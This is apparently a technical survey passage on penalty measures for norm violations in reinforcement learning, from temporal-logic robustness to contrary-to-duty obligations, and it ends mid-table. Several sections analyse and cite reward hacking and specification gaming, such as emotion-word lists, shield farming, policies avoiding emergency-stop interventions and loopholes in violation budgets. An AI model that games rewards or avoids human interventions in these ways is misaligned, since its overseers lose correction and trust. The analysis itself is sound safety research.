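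Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximize a sum of step-by-step rewards, whereas robustness is a minimum or maximum over a whole trace. Aksaray and colleagues point out that the best action also depends on how much time is left. If a robot at x = 2 must reach x > 3 before a deadline, it has to head there at once when one step remains, but it can go elsewhere first when there is plenty of time.

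For a plain "always" norm, the remedy is to include the lowest margin so far, starting at zero, in the learner's state and to penalize each new low by its difference from the previous one. In trace A, the robot receives a penalty of 0.2 at the first speeding step and none at the other five. Without discounting, the penalties add up to the capped robustness, so both measures rank the traces in the same order.

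Nested operators are harder. In one of Aksaray and colleagues' examples, an agent has to visit regions A and B at least once every three minutes for ten minutes:

□[0,7] (◇[0,3] A ∧ ◇[0,3] B)

The agent now has to know when it last visited each region. In 2016 the researchers solved this by combining the last τ states into a single state, with τ long enough to evaluate the inner part of the formula. They also replaced the outer minimum or maximum with an approximation that adds up over time, and a parameter β controls how close it is. For example, maximizing the smooth minimum amounts to minimizing Σ exp(−βρᵢ), which the learner can add up one step at a time. With β = 10, the three corridor traces stay in the same order as under robustness. With β = 1, the sums are 11.3 for A, 11.7 for B and 11.0 for C, so A and C change places.

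Wang and colleagues later used the same construction for time robustness. Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler (2020) note in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* that it turns an environment with m states into one with m^τ, where τ is the number of steps in the history. A hundred states and a history of ten steps give 10²⁰ states. They instead store a flag for each part of the formula, which is much more compact but covers only formulas with two layers of temporal operators. One baseline in *TGPO* (2025), a paper on learning STL tasks, includes the entire trajectory in the learner's state and replaces the table with a neural network. The learner receives the robustness as its reward once, at the end of the run. This reward ranks runs of equal length exactly as robustness does, but gives the learner no earlier feedback.

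### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that gives the learner a reward when it moves between states, much as a restraining bolt gives a penalty. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, let STL formulas trigger those moves. Because the agent learns from a run before it ends, they compute an interval that must contain the final robustness. Suppose the corridor robot has a top speed of 2.0 m/s and has just driven at 1.2 m/s for the first time. Whatever it does next, its final robustness will lie between −1.0 and −0.2. The upper end is already below zero, so the violation is certain and the machine can respond immediately.

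In one test, a cart had to balance a pole while it moved to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 while in B. Some agents stayed on the left and collected 2 points per step indefinitely. The researchers therefore added a formula that ends the run if the cart has spent 300 consecutive steps on the left, starting between steps 100 and 200:

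◇[100,200] □[0,300] (x < 0)

With this rule, all ten training runs reached about 3,000 points. Without it, some remained at about 800.

In another test, an agent had to pick up a key and open a door. The baseline was proximal policy optimization with the environment's own reward. On a 12 by 12 grid, agents with the reward machine averaged a reward of 0.98 and finished in 27 steps, against 0.20 and 926 steps for the baseline. Each method had only five training runs, and the baseline's average and spread match one success and four failures. The two methods tied on a 7 by 7 grid, yet the baseline did badly on the smallest grid, 6 by 6, so chance evidently played a large part. The formulas used only yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent had the key, so the benefit probably came from dividing the task into stages and had little to do with robustness.

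The rewards in these machines do not rank traces as robustness does. Each transition gives a fixed reward, so a violation of 1.0 m/s receives the same penalty as one of 0.2 m/s unless the designer adds another threshold. For the corridor norm, the result would be a count or a stepped penalty, depending on how the machine is designed.

Bozkurt and colleagues keep some information about the margin. Their machine converts each margin into a probability that the predicate holds, and divides the probability among the states of an automaton with clocks. At every step, the learner earns a reward proportional to the probability in accepting states. In their worked example, the probability is the margin plus 0.5, limited to the range from 0 to 1. Under the speed norm, each step keeps that fraction of the accepting state's probability there and moves the rest permanently to a rejecting state. If the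 robot drives at 0.5 m/s or less when it is not speeding, trace A ends with 0.3⁶, or about 0.0007, in the accepting state, trace B with 0, and trace C with 0.2³, or 0.008. By final probability, B is the worst, but A is now worse than C, because the machine multiplies the probabilities from all the violating steps, while robustness takes only the lowest margin. The total reward also depends on timing, since an early violation lowers the reward at every later step.

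The experiments covered five simulated environments, from a cart and pole to a robotic hand. In each, one position signal had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. A harder version also required a return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The baselines received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, or had a recurrent neural network as memory, and their reward at each step was a running robustness score. On the easier task, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the baselines in every environment except one with a robot arm, where the baselines were competitive. On the harder task, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machines stayed at or near the optimum.

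This is good evidence that a clocked automaton works better as memory than a list of past positions. It is weaker evidence against using robustness as a reward, because a sum of running scores is not the robustness of the trace. A version of the machine that ignored the size of the margins satisfied the formulas almost as often, though usually by a smaller margin. Negative robustness was also set to zero before averaging, so the results do not show how badly the failing agents broke the rules.

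### Rewards from a tube

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, avoid both the history and the automaton. They first compute a spatiotemporal tube, a region that moves and changes shape over time, such that any trajectory inside it satisfies the formula. The learner then needs to know only its present state and the time. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at each step is

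k(r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖)

where x is the robot's position and k is a positive constant. The reward is highest at the centre of the tube, zero at the wall and negative outside.

The researchers tested the method on a wheeled robot, a cart and pole, and a simulated spacecraft. The wheeled robot had to stay in one region from 15 to 20 seconds, reach another between 33 and 35 seconds, and avoid two obstacles. Computing its tube took about a minute, and training took about an hour. On the spacecraft, the trained policy kept the control input within the limit of 700 newton-metres, while the baseline, an existing controller derived by analysis, exceeded it. The researchers show example trajectories but report no success rates, and they compare their method with other learning methods only in a list of features.

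The cart left its tube slightly between 10 and 12 seconds and then returned. The researchers count this as an advantage because some analytical controllers fail completely at the tube's boundary. They concede that even a brief exit could mean a collision in safety-critical settings. Leaving the tube does not necessarily break the norm, since staying inside it is only one way to comply.

The tube reward differs most from robustness as a measure of violation, because it adds positive and negative margins together. Suppose the speed norm is a tube from 0 to 1 m/s with k = 1, so the reward at each one-second step is the distance to the nearer wall, counted as negative outside the tube. A robot that drives at 0.95 m/s for ten seconds complies throughout and receives a total reward of 0.5. A robot that drives at 0.5 m/s for nine seconds and 2.0 m/s for one second violates the norm but receives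 4.5 − 1.0 = 3.5. Robustness ranks the two traces in the opposite order, at 0.05 and −1.0. Capping each step's reward at zero would correct this, and the total would then be the negative of the summed excess.

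## What a reward-maximizing learner prefers under each measure

The measures described so far disagree about the three corridor traces. Worst excess in this table is robustness with its sign reversed.

| Trace | Onsets | Violating steps | Worst excess | Summed excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 0.2 m/s | 1.2 m |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.3 m/s | 0.9 m |

Traces A and B tie for least bad by number of onsets. Trace B is least bad by duration, trace A by worst excess and trace C by summed excess. Each trace is also the worst under at least one measure.

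However, compared with a robot that drives at the limit, the robot gains a different distance in each trace: 1.2 m in A, 1.0 m in B and 0.9 m in C. A learner usually breaks a speed limit because it gains something, and it then looks for the way to get that gain with the smallest penalty. A fairer comparison therefore holds the gain fixed.

### Making up 1.2 metres

The following derivation is an illustration with invented numbers. A robot is 1.2 m behind schedule and has six seconds to catch up. It can exceed the limit by at most 1 m/s, and arriving on time is worth more than any penalty it could incur. Time runs in one-second steps, and there is no discounting. If eᵢ is the excess at step i, the robot has to choose six numbers between 0 and 1 such that

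e₁ + e₂ + … + e₆ = 1.2

With a penalty on duration, the robot maximizes its reward by breaking the norm in as few steps as possible. It can gain at most 1.0 m per step, so it needs two. It can split the distance evenly or drive 1.0 m/s over the limit in one step and 0.2 m/s over in the other, but it must drive at least 0.6 m/s over in one of them. With shorter time steps, it has to drive closer to its top speed. With half-second steps, it needs three, at an average of 0.8 m/s over the limit. With tenth-of-a-second steps, it needs twelve, all at the full 1.0 m/s over.

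With a penalty on worst excess, the robot instead speeds slightly for all six seconds, as in trace A. The six excesses average 0.2, so the largest must be at least 0.2, and it equals 0.2 only if all six are the same.

Summed excess is 1.2 m whatever the robot does, so the penalty doesn't affect its choice. Something incidental, such as battery use or noise in training, will determine how it drives.

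For squared excess, write each eᵢ as 0.2 + dᵢ, where the dᵢ add up to zero. Then

Σ eᵢ² = 0.24 + Σ dᵢ²

which is lowest when every dᵢ is zero, so the robot again chooses six mild steps. An onset count gives every unbroken episode the same score, and the robot only has to avoid slowing down and starting again.

| Way to gain 1.2 m | Onsets | Violating steps | Worst excess | Summed excess | Squared excess |
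|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step at 1.0 m/s over, the next at 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.04 |
| Two consecutive steps at 0.6 m/s over | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Three separate steps at 0.4 m/s over | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Six consecutive steps at 0.2 m/s over | 1 | 6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.24 |

Suppose more generally that the penalty for each second is f(e), with f(0) = 0. The robot spreads its speeding out if f curves upwards, as the square does, and concentrates it if f curves downwards. Duration is an extreme case of downward curvature, because its penalty jumps to the full amount at the smallest excess and then stays flat.

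A designer can combine the two by charging c for every second over the limit plus k times the squared excess. Gaining a distance d at a constant excess e takes d/e seconds, so it costs

d(c/e + ke)

which is lowest at e = √(c/k). The distance has dropped out, so the ratio of c to k alone determines how fast a hurried robot will want to drive. If k is nine times c, that speed is about 0.33 m/s over the limit. With whole one-second steps, the robot in the example would speed for four seconds at 0.3 m/s over.

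### When speeding is optional

Now suppose the robot is on time, but each extra metre it covers in those six seconds is worth 1 point. It can then choose whether to speed at all.

| Penalty | When the robot speeds | How it speeds |
|---|---|---|
| r per onset | r below 6 | 1.0 m/s over for six seconds |
| c per second of violation | c below 1 | 1.0 m/s over for six seconds |
| w per m/s of worst excess | w below 6 | 1.0 m/s over for six seconds |
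| k per metre of summed excess | k below 1 | 1.0 m/s over for six seconds |
| k times squared excess, per second | Always | 1/(2k) m/s over for six seconds, if k is at least 0.5 |

Under the first four penalties, the robot either complies or drives as fast as it can for as long as it can. For onsets and worst excess, the penalty needed to make it comply also grows with how long it could break the norm. In a corridor that takes sixty seconds to cross, r or w would have to be 60 instead of 6. Either penalty, if tuned in a short corridor, could fail to make the robot comply in a long one.

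The squared penalty has the opposite weakness. It restrains the robot but never makes it comply fully, because a small enough excess earns more than the penalty takes away. With k = 5, the robot drives 0.1 m/s over the limit throughout. Adding a fixed penalty of c for each second over the limit corrects this. The robot's net gain per second is then e − c − ke², which is at most 1/(4k) − c, so it complies once c is above 1/(4k), or only 0.05 points per second when k = 5.

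### The price of going further

These results depend largely on the added penalty for doing more wrong once a robot has already broken the norm. Suppose the robot has just driven 0.3 m/s over the limit for one second. The next table gives the additional score for three ways it could do more wrong.

| Measure | Another second at the same speed | 0.1 m/s more in the first second | A separate one-second episode later, at the same speed |
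|---|---|---|---|
| Onsets | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Duration | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Worst excess | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Summed excess | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Squared excess | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Wherever the table has a zero, the robot can do that further wrong for free.

Economists discuss the same problem in criminal law. Stigler (1970), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, uses the term marginal deterrence for the effect of a penalty on the decision to commit a worse offence instead of a lesser one. If the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, Stigler argues, it does nothing extra to deter an assailant from killing. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well take $5,000. In a footnote he gives the algebra. If an offender gains Y, and pays a fixed fine f with probability p, the expected utility is

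pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

This always rises with Y, so a fixed fine encourages larger crimes among those it does not deter. For the robot in a simulator, p = 1.

Stigler also holds that harm grows faster than the size of an offence, so a theft of $1,000 is more than twice as harmful as one of $500. If the same is true of speeding near pedestrians, the penalty should grow faster than the excess speed, and summed excess penalizes sharp violations too lightly. Legislators can only make punishments so heavy, so they have to keep penalties for minor offences low to leave heavier ones for worse offences. The designer of a reward function can increase the penalty for a worse violation without reducing the penalty for a mild one.

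A penalty on the number of onsets can be smaller for continuing a violation than for stopping and later resuming it. Suppose the robot has a reason to speed in the first, third and fifth seconds but none in between. It incurs three onsets if it slows down in the gaps, but only one if it keeps speeding. The car that Reyes Castro and colleagues simulated stayed in the wrong lane between obstacles for the same reason. A penalty on worst excess doesn't increase when the robot speeds through the gaps, provided that it goes no faster than before. Penalties on duration, summed excess and squared excess all give it a reason to slow down.

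### Violations in the distant future

The derivations above ignore discounting. With γ = 0.9, a violation at step 20 has a weight of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so a 10-point penalty counts as about 1.2 points today. A robot would accept a job worth 2 points today even if it made that violation certain.

The guarantee that Neufeld and colleagues prove for maximally compliant policies concerns the discounted count, so it allows some odd choices. With γ = 0.9, a violation that begins at step 22 and never ends scores 0.9²²/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.98, while a single violation now scores 1. A learner that minimizes the discounted count would therefore choose to break the norm permanently, starting in 22 steps, over breaking it once now.

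Discounting also breaks the tie between mild and sharp speeding under summed excess. To make up 1.2 m with the lowest penalty, the robot now waits until the fifth second, then drives 0.2 m/s over the limit in that second and 1.0 m/s over in the sixth. Discounted back to the first second, the penalty is 0.72, compared with 0.94 for driving 0.2 m/s over the limit in all six seconds. Discounting has less effect under squared excess. The plan with the lowest penalty has an excess that rises gradually from 0.15 to 0.26 m/s, so the robot still speeds mildly throughout.

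A discount factor closer to 1 reduces all these effects. With γ = 0.99, a violation at step 20 has a weight of 0.82. If every run has a definite end, a designer can omit discounting.

### Ending the run early

Suppose a robot is already breaking a norm and cannot stop doing so for another eight seconds, perhaps because its load is too wide for the corridor. It loses 1 point for each second and gains 6 for the delivery at the end, so carrying on would lose it 2 points overall. If it can end the run immediately, it loses nothing more, so it abandons the delivery.

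This may be what the designer wanted if the violation ends when the run does. But if the robot has parked in the middle of the corridor, people still can't get past it after the run ends, even though the violation is no longer counted.

A robot that is violating the norm has an incentive to end the run if the measure is duration, summed excess or squared excess, because these penalties keep growing while the violation lasts. The same growth gives it a reason to end the violation quickly. With an onset count or worst excess, the robot has already incurred the penalty and cannot reduce it by ending the run.

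The same effect occurs outside norm learning. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) studies idealized learning agents and finds that they seek their own termination when rewards are negative and avoid it when rewards are positive. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes two small environments that isolate the effect. In each, an agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or go to a third state that ends the run. Every reward is +1 in the first environment, so staying is best, and −1 in the second, so leaving is best. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards stopping does badly in the first and well in the second. If a designer adds a constant to make every reward positive, the agent again has an incentive to stall, as it does with a bonus for compliance.

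Ending the run can also work as an unintended penalty. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert can press an emergency stop when a trained policy goes wrong. The researchers at first let the learner treat each stop as a true end, with no reward possible afterward. Because losing all later reward outweighed everything else, the policy learned to avoid interventions even when they carried no penalty, and its success rate collapsed.

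The researchers solved this by treating the stop as a truncation. The run ends, but the learner's estimate still includes the value of the state that would have come next. If a robot quit in the middle of a violation, the same method would still count the penalties it was about to incur. To estimate those penalties, the learner would need enough experience of runs that continue.

### Budgets for violations

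Instead of setting a price, a designer can set a limit. In constrained reinforcement learning, each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the learner maximizes expected reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget B. The usual training method, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, turns the limit back into a price. If V_R is the expected return and V_C the expected total cost, the learner maximizes

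V_R − λ(V_C − B)

where λ is a multiplier that is never negative. While the policy exceeds the budget, λ grows and violations become more expensive. If the policy stays within the budget with room to spare, λ falls towards zero and violations cost nothing.

In the example where each metre is worth a point, a robot with a budget of three violating seconds per run drives at 1.0 m/s over the limit for exactly three seconds, because it has no reason to use less. The textbook also discounts the cost, so with γ = 0.9 a violating second at step 20 would use up only 0.12 of a second of the budget.

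A budget on the total does not restrict any single action. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this objection and derives a limit for each step from the remaining budget, the remaining time and the context. Suppose the limit is the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. A budget of 1.2 m of summed excess over six seconds then allows an excess of 0.2 m/s at the first step, so the robot can drive as in trace A but cannot begin with a burst. But unused allowance accumulates. If the robot complies for five seconds, the rule allows any speed it can reach in the sixth, so the designer would also need a fixed ceiling.

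Averages allow further trade-offs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee anything about a particular run. For example, nine runs without a violation and one with thirty seconds of violation average three seconds per run. In *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), the budget applies to an average over contexts, so the best policy may exceed it in some contexts if it stays below it in others. A robot could thus speed in a crowded corridor and offset those violations by committing fewer in a corridor where it had no reason to hurry.

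That paper therefore scores the learner with a measure that adds up only the overruns, as does *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025). If Cₜ is the expected cost of the policy that the learner uses in run t, the two ways of adding up are

Σ (Cₜ − B) and Σ max(0, Cₜ − B)

Suppose the budget is three seconds and the learner alternates between a policy that never speeds and one that speeds for six seconds. Over ten runs, the first sum is 0 and the second is 15.

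The second sum still misses some violations, because Cₜ is an expectation. Suppose a policy tosses a coin at the start of each run and then speeds for either zero or six seconds. Cₜ is always exactly three, so the policy scores zero under both sums, although it exceeds three seconds in half its runs. A designer can address this by limiting the probability that a run exceeds the budget, but this limit doesn't depend on the size of the overrun.

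### Evidence from trained agents

No published experiment seems to have compared what the same agent learns when trained under onset counts, durations, summed excess and robustness. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It compares penalties for overspending, but its limits are on resources, so its results carry over to norms only by analogy.

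The researchers trained language models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to complete tasks in simulated apps and in a text-based grid world. Each agent had a budget, measured in steps, generated text or calls to other software, and was told at every turn how much remained. They used the same training procedure to compare ten rewards that take the budget into account. The table shows what a successful run receives under four of them, depending on how much the agent used. A failure within the budget receives 0 under all four. The last column shows how far, on average, each reward's rate of success within budget fell below that of the best method at each budget.

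| Reward | Within budget | 1.1 times budget | 2 times budget | 3 times budget | Shortfall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 6.00 |
| Linear-Mag | 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14.01 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 3.82 |

Linear-Mag did worst of all ten, which fits the analysis of marginal penalties. An agent that succeeds after using three times its budget still earns 0.5, more than it would by failing within the budget. Exceeding the budget therefore increases the agent's reward whenever it turns a failure into a success. Once the agent has used twice its budget, going further over doesn't reduce its reward any more.

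Lamb and colleagues found that agents that exceeded the budget under Gate and Gate-Neg generally did so by a small amount. This is harder to reconcile with the derivation, which suggests large overruns because both measures treat a small overrun exactly like a large one. The overruns were probably small because an agent loses its reward for success as soon as it overspends, so it gains nothing by spending more. The speeding robot, by contrast, keeps every metre it gains. A flat penalty therefore seems much less dangerous when it also cancels the benefit of the violation. In the corridor, the designer could withhold the delivery reward from any run that includes speeding, although a robot that had already sped would then have no reason to deliver the parcel.

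Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to their budgets most reliably, but they succeeded within budget less often than agents trained with Gate. The researchers suggest that the heavier penalty made the Gate-Neg agents hesitant near the limit.

Penalties that depend on the size of an overrun also have an advantage during training. The algorithm compares each run with the average of a group of runs at the same task. If every run in the group overspends, Gate gives them all 0 and the agent learns nothing from the comparison, whereas a penalty that grows with the overrun still gives higher scores to runs with smaller overruns. The method with the lowest shortfall, 2.92 points, combined a penalty for the size of an overrun with a penalty that the training procedure raised when overruns were frequent. The frequency penalty alone had a shortfall of 7.46 points. These results give some support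 for measuring both how often and how badly an agent breaks a rule, but most of the comparisons use a single training run per method, and all use one family of models.

*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) provides a clearer case of exploitation. It trains a model to name emotions in free text. The scoring ignored synonyms and did not penalize extra words. Each additional word made a match with the correct answer more likely, so the model learned to produce long lists of emotion words. The researchers responded with three alternative length penalties, from strict to loose.

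An agent can also gain reward by repeating an event when the score counts each occurrence but subtracts nothing when the event is reversed. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, including a 2019 case from the game StarCraft II. Agents earned reward for damaging enemy shields, which regenerate, so they let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing off their opponents. Giving a speeding robot points for each return to the speed limit would create the same kind of cycle.

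An agent that behaves strangely after a change of penalty is not always following the policy that the new penalty makes optimal. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, has an agent cross a grid to a goal eight steps away, with a pit only four steps away. When the reward for the pit was set at +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs. The goal was still the better choice, since a calculation of the best policy showed that the pit becomes better only when its reward is above 7.774. The agent kept falling into the pit before it could discover what the goal was worth, which looks like exploitation of the pit's reward.

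Penalties can cause similar failures. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. Penalties early in training made it so cautious that it moved back and forth between two states and never reached the goal. To find out whether a measure of violation is at fault, a researcher has to compare the trained policy with the optimal one, which is feasible to compute only in small environments.

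### Tests for a measure

A designer can examine a measure before training anything, by altering a trace and checking how the score responds. Five alterations cover most of the problems so far:

- **Length:** the robot speeds for one second longer, with the same excess.
- **Depth:** it speeds for the same time with a larger excess.
- **Repetition:** it speeds for the same total time with the same excess, but in several separate episodes.
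- **Time step:** it drives exactly as before, and the designer records the trace in shorter steps.
- **Splitting:** it drives exactly as before, and the designer writes the same rule twice.

The score should normally rise in the first three cases and stay the same in the last two. In this table, "duration" and both kinds of excess are integrals over time, and the designer adds each of them up across norms, along with the onsets. Worst excess is the largest excess across all norms.

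| Measure | Length | Depth | Repetition | Time step | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onset count | Same | Same | Rises | Nearly the same | Doubles |
| Flagged steps | Rises | Same | Same | Rises | Same |
| Duration | Rises | Same | Same | Nearly the same | Doubles |
| Worst excess | Same | Rises | Same | Nearly the same | Same |
| Summed excess | Rises | Rises | Same | Nearly the same | Doubles |
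| Squared excess | Rises | Rises | Same | Nearly the same | Doubles |

None of the six measures passes every test. The squared excess plus a penalty per onset passes the first four, but the designer has to choose the size of the penalty, which must be small enough that the robot still prefers to slow down between episodes. The repetition test is the most debatable, because some norms protect people only from total exposure, and for those norms a score that ignores the number of episodes is correct.

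Whether splitting changes a measure's result depends mainly on how the designer combines norms. Varnai and Dimarogonas list a related requirement among the desirable properties of robustness metrics. Combining a margin with itself should give the same margin, and rewriting a formula in an equivalent form should not change its score. The minimum and the average both meet the first requirement when there is only one rule, but the average fails it when there is a second. If the margins are −1 and −0.2, the average is −0.6, but if the designer writes the first rule twice, it becomes −0.73. The minimum is −1 in both cases. Varnai and Dimarogonas show that a metric that registers partial improvements cannot also be independent of how its terms are grouped, so it may be unavoidable that scores depend somewhat on how the rules are written.

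These tests apply to the score of a trace, but the learner responds to the trace's discounted return. The designer should therefore repeat them on the return and add two more, one that moves the violation twenty steps later and one that ends the run partway through the violation. If either change greatly reduces the penalty, a capable learner will probably discover it.

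## Duties that arise when another duty is broken

A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that comes into force when an agent breaks another duty. The original duty is the primary duty, and the one triggered by breaking it is the secondary duty. For example, a driver must not hit a parked car, but a driver who does hit one must leave a name and address. In the merchant game, the primary duty is to stay out of dangerous areas, and the secondary duty is to negotiate with any bandits who attack there.

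The measures compared so far reflect how often, for how long and how far an agent breaks a norm. When breaking a norm creates a secondary duty, the measure should also reflect what the agent does about the violation.

### The puzzles of Chisholm and Forrester

Philosophers struggled to express such duties in logic long before anyone tried to train an agent to follow them. In standard deontic logic, a simple and widely used system, Op means that p ought to be the case. It is true if p holds in every ideal situation. The formula p → q means "if p, then q", and is false only when p is true and q is false. Three rules cause the trouble:

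- O(p → q) and Op together imply Oq.
- Op and O¬p cannot both be true.
- If p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq.

Chisholm (1963), in *Contrary-to-Duty Imperatives and Deontic Logic*, gave an example with four sentences.

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| A man ought to go and help his neighbours | O(go) |
| It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming | O(go → tell) |
| If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming | ¬go → O(¬tell) |
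| He does not go | ¬go |

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. But O(go) and O(go → tell) imply O(tell), while the last two formulas imply O(¬tell), so the logic makes the example contradictory.

Rewriting either conditional removes the contradiction but makes that conditional redundant. If the duty to tell becomes go → O(tell), it is true simply because the man does not go. If the duty not to tell becomes O(¬go → ¬tell), it follows from O(go), because the man goes in every ideal situation. O(¬go → tell) follows for the same reason, so the formula no longer guides a man who stays at home.

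Forrester (1984) presented a shorter puzzle in *Gentle Murder, or the Adverbial Samaritan*. People ought not to murder, but anyone who does ought to do so gently. If someone commits a murder, the secondary duty gives O(gentle murder). A gentle murder is still a murder, so the third rule gives O(murder), which contradicts the primary duty.

### Ranking situations

Both puzzles arise because standard deontic logic defines duties using only ideal situations. No murder happens in an ideal situation, so ideal situations cannot be used to determine how a murderer ought to act.

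Jones and Pörn (1985), in *Ideality, Sub-ideality and Deontic Logic*, distinguished ideal versions of a situation from sub-ideal ones. Prakken and Sergot (1996), in *Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, treated a secondary duty as holding relative to a context where the primary duty is already broken.

This reply is useful for a learning agent because it suggests a ranking. In Forrester's example, no murder is best, a gentle murder is worse, and a brutal murder is worst. The primary duty picks out the best situations overall, and the secondary duty picks out the best of those that contain a murder. The two duties no longer conflict, because they compare different sets of situations. The primary duty remains in force, since a gentle murder still ranks below no murder.

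A designer can turn this ranking into penalties of 0 for the ideal outcome, r₁ for breaking only the primary duty, and r₁ + r₂ for breaking both. Any positive r₁ and r₂ give the right order, but their sizes matter once the agent also has a task to do.

### Why a flat penalty loses the secondary duty

A flat penalty is the same amount p for a step whether the agent breaks one norm or several. Once the merchant is in a dangerous area and under attack, it has already received p for that step. The table compares two of its options.

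| Action | Duties broken | Flat penalty | Separate penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the goods | Primary | p | r₁ |
| Fight | Primary and secondary | p | r₁ + r₂ |

Suppose the merchant loses c points of task reward by handing over the goods. Under the flat penalty, it loses p + c in total if it hands them over and only p if it fights, so fighting is better for every value of p. A larger penalty may keep the merchant out of avoidable danger, but it cannot make the merchant negotiate in an area it has to cross.

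This explains why the merchant fought when Neufeld trained it with the flat penalty from *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*. With the number of broken norms as a tie-breaker, the merchant gave up its goods.

The tie-breaker depends on how a violation is defined. The earlier method counted an action as a violation only if it could prove that the action was forbidden, which is a problem when an agent can fulfil a secondary duty in several ways. In Neufeld's example, a merchant may negotiate by either unloading its goods or singing. If the designer writes these options as a duty to unload and a duty to sing, each duty forbids the other action, because the merchant can take only one action at a time. Neufeld's later definition avoids this problem because unloading and singing both count as negotiating.

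### Why one constraint cannot express both duties

A single temporal-logic formula divides traces into only two groups, those that satisfy it and those that don't. Forrester's example needs three ranks, so a designer who trains the agent to satisfy one formula in order to avoid penalties has to decide which group contains the gentle murders.

In *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Neufeld and colleagues examine both full and weak compliance. A trace is fully compliant if the agent breaks no duty. It is weakly compliant if, whenever the agent breaks a duty, it keeps a secondary duty that the violation triggers.

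An agent that never breaks the primary duty never triggers the secondary duty, so it cannot break that one either. The formula for both duties therefore accepts exactly the same traces as the formula for the primary duty alone.

Under weak compliance, the primary duty makes no difference to whether a trace passes. The trace passes if the agent keeps the primary duty, or breaks it but keeps the secondary duty, so it fails only when the agent breaches the secondary duty. The proof of this result assumes that no other norm depends on the primary duty being in force, and that the secondary duty has no further duty behind it.

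The merchant game illustrates both failures. Full compliance traps the merchant at home. Under weak compliance, the merchant profits most by passing through both dangerous areas, although it could avoid one of them. The researchers worked out these routes by hand instead of training agents on the formulas.

They also tried a supervisor, a program that filters a trained agent's actions as it runs. When no action complies with every norm, it allows those that conflict with the fewest rules. The supervisor produced the right behaviour in the merchant game, but such a filter does not look ahead.

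Weak compliance suits some legal rules. If a contract lets a firm either deliver on time or pay compensation, the other party may be equally content with either. But if a rule forbids murder and adds that any murder must be gentle, weak compliance is unsuitable because it would permit any number of gentle murders.

### A separate violation specification

The remedy is to give each duty its own violation specification and its own penalty. For the merchant, the specifications are:

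- Primary duty: ◇danger
- Secondary duty: ◇(danger ∧ attacked ∧ ¬unload)

A merchant that fights satisfies both formulas, one that hands over its goods satisfies only the first, and one that avoids danger satisfies neither. Together, the two formulas can therefore distinguish the three ranks, which a single formula cannot do.

The penalties then have to be large enough. Let g be the task reward that an agent gains by breaking the primary duty, and c the cost of then fulfilling the secondary one. Without discounting, its options are worth:

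| Behaviour | Value |
|---|---|
| Keep the primary duty | 0 |
| Break it and fulfil the secondary duty | g − c − r₁ |
| Break both | g − r₁ − r₂ |

After a violation, the agent fulfils the secondary duty if r₂ is greater than c. If r₁ is also greater than g − c, the agent keeps the primary duty whenever it can. A burdensome repair therefore also deters the original violation, so r₁ can be small.

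The results for ordered restraining bolts fit this analysis. Neufeld and colleagues (2025) used a version of the game that forces the merchant to keep moving towards the market. They computed the smallest sufficient penalties for the merchant's two duties as 2.9 for being in danger and 67.7 for failing to unload when attacked. The trained merchant gave up its goods in the first dangerous area and avoided the second.

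The penalty for danger is probably so small because a merchant that expects to lose its goods has little reason to enter a second dangerous area. As with the market duty, the penalties do not measure how wrong each violation is, and they depend on what the merchant is carrying. A merchant carrying little would lose little more than 2.9 points by entering, so it might enter for a small gain.

### Giving up a turn in Pac-Man

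In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues tested a secondary duty in Pac-Man. After eating a ghost, the agent had to give up a turn by choosing the action "stop". They combined this duty with the ban on eating ghosts and a higher-priority duty to eat one early in the game. An agent that follows this ranking therefore has to break the ban once per game and then give up a turn.

| Agent | Ghosts eaten per game | Failures to stop per game | Failures per ghost eaten |
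|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no norms | 3.64 | 3.39 | 93% |
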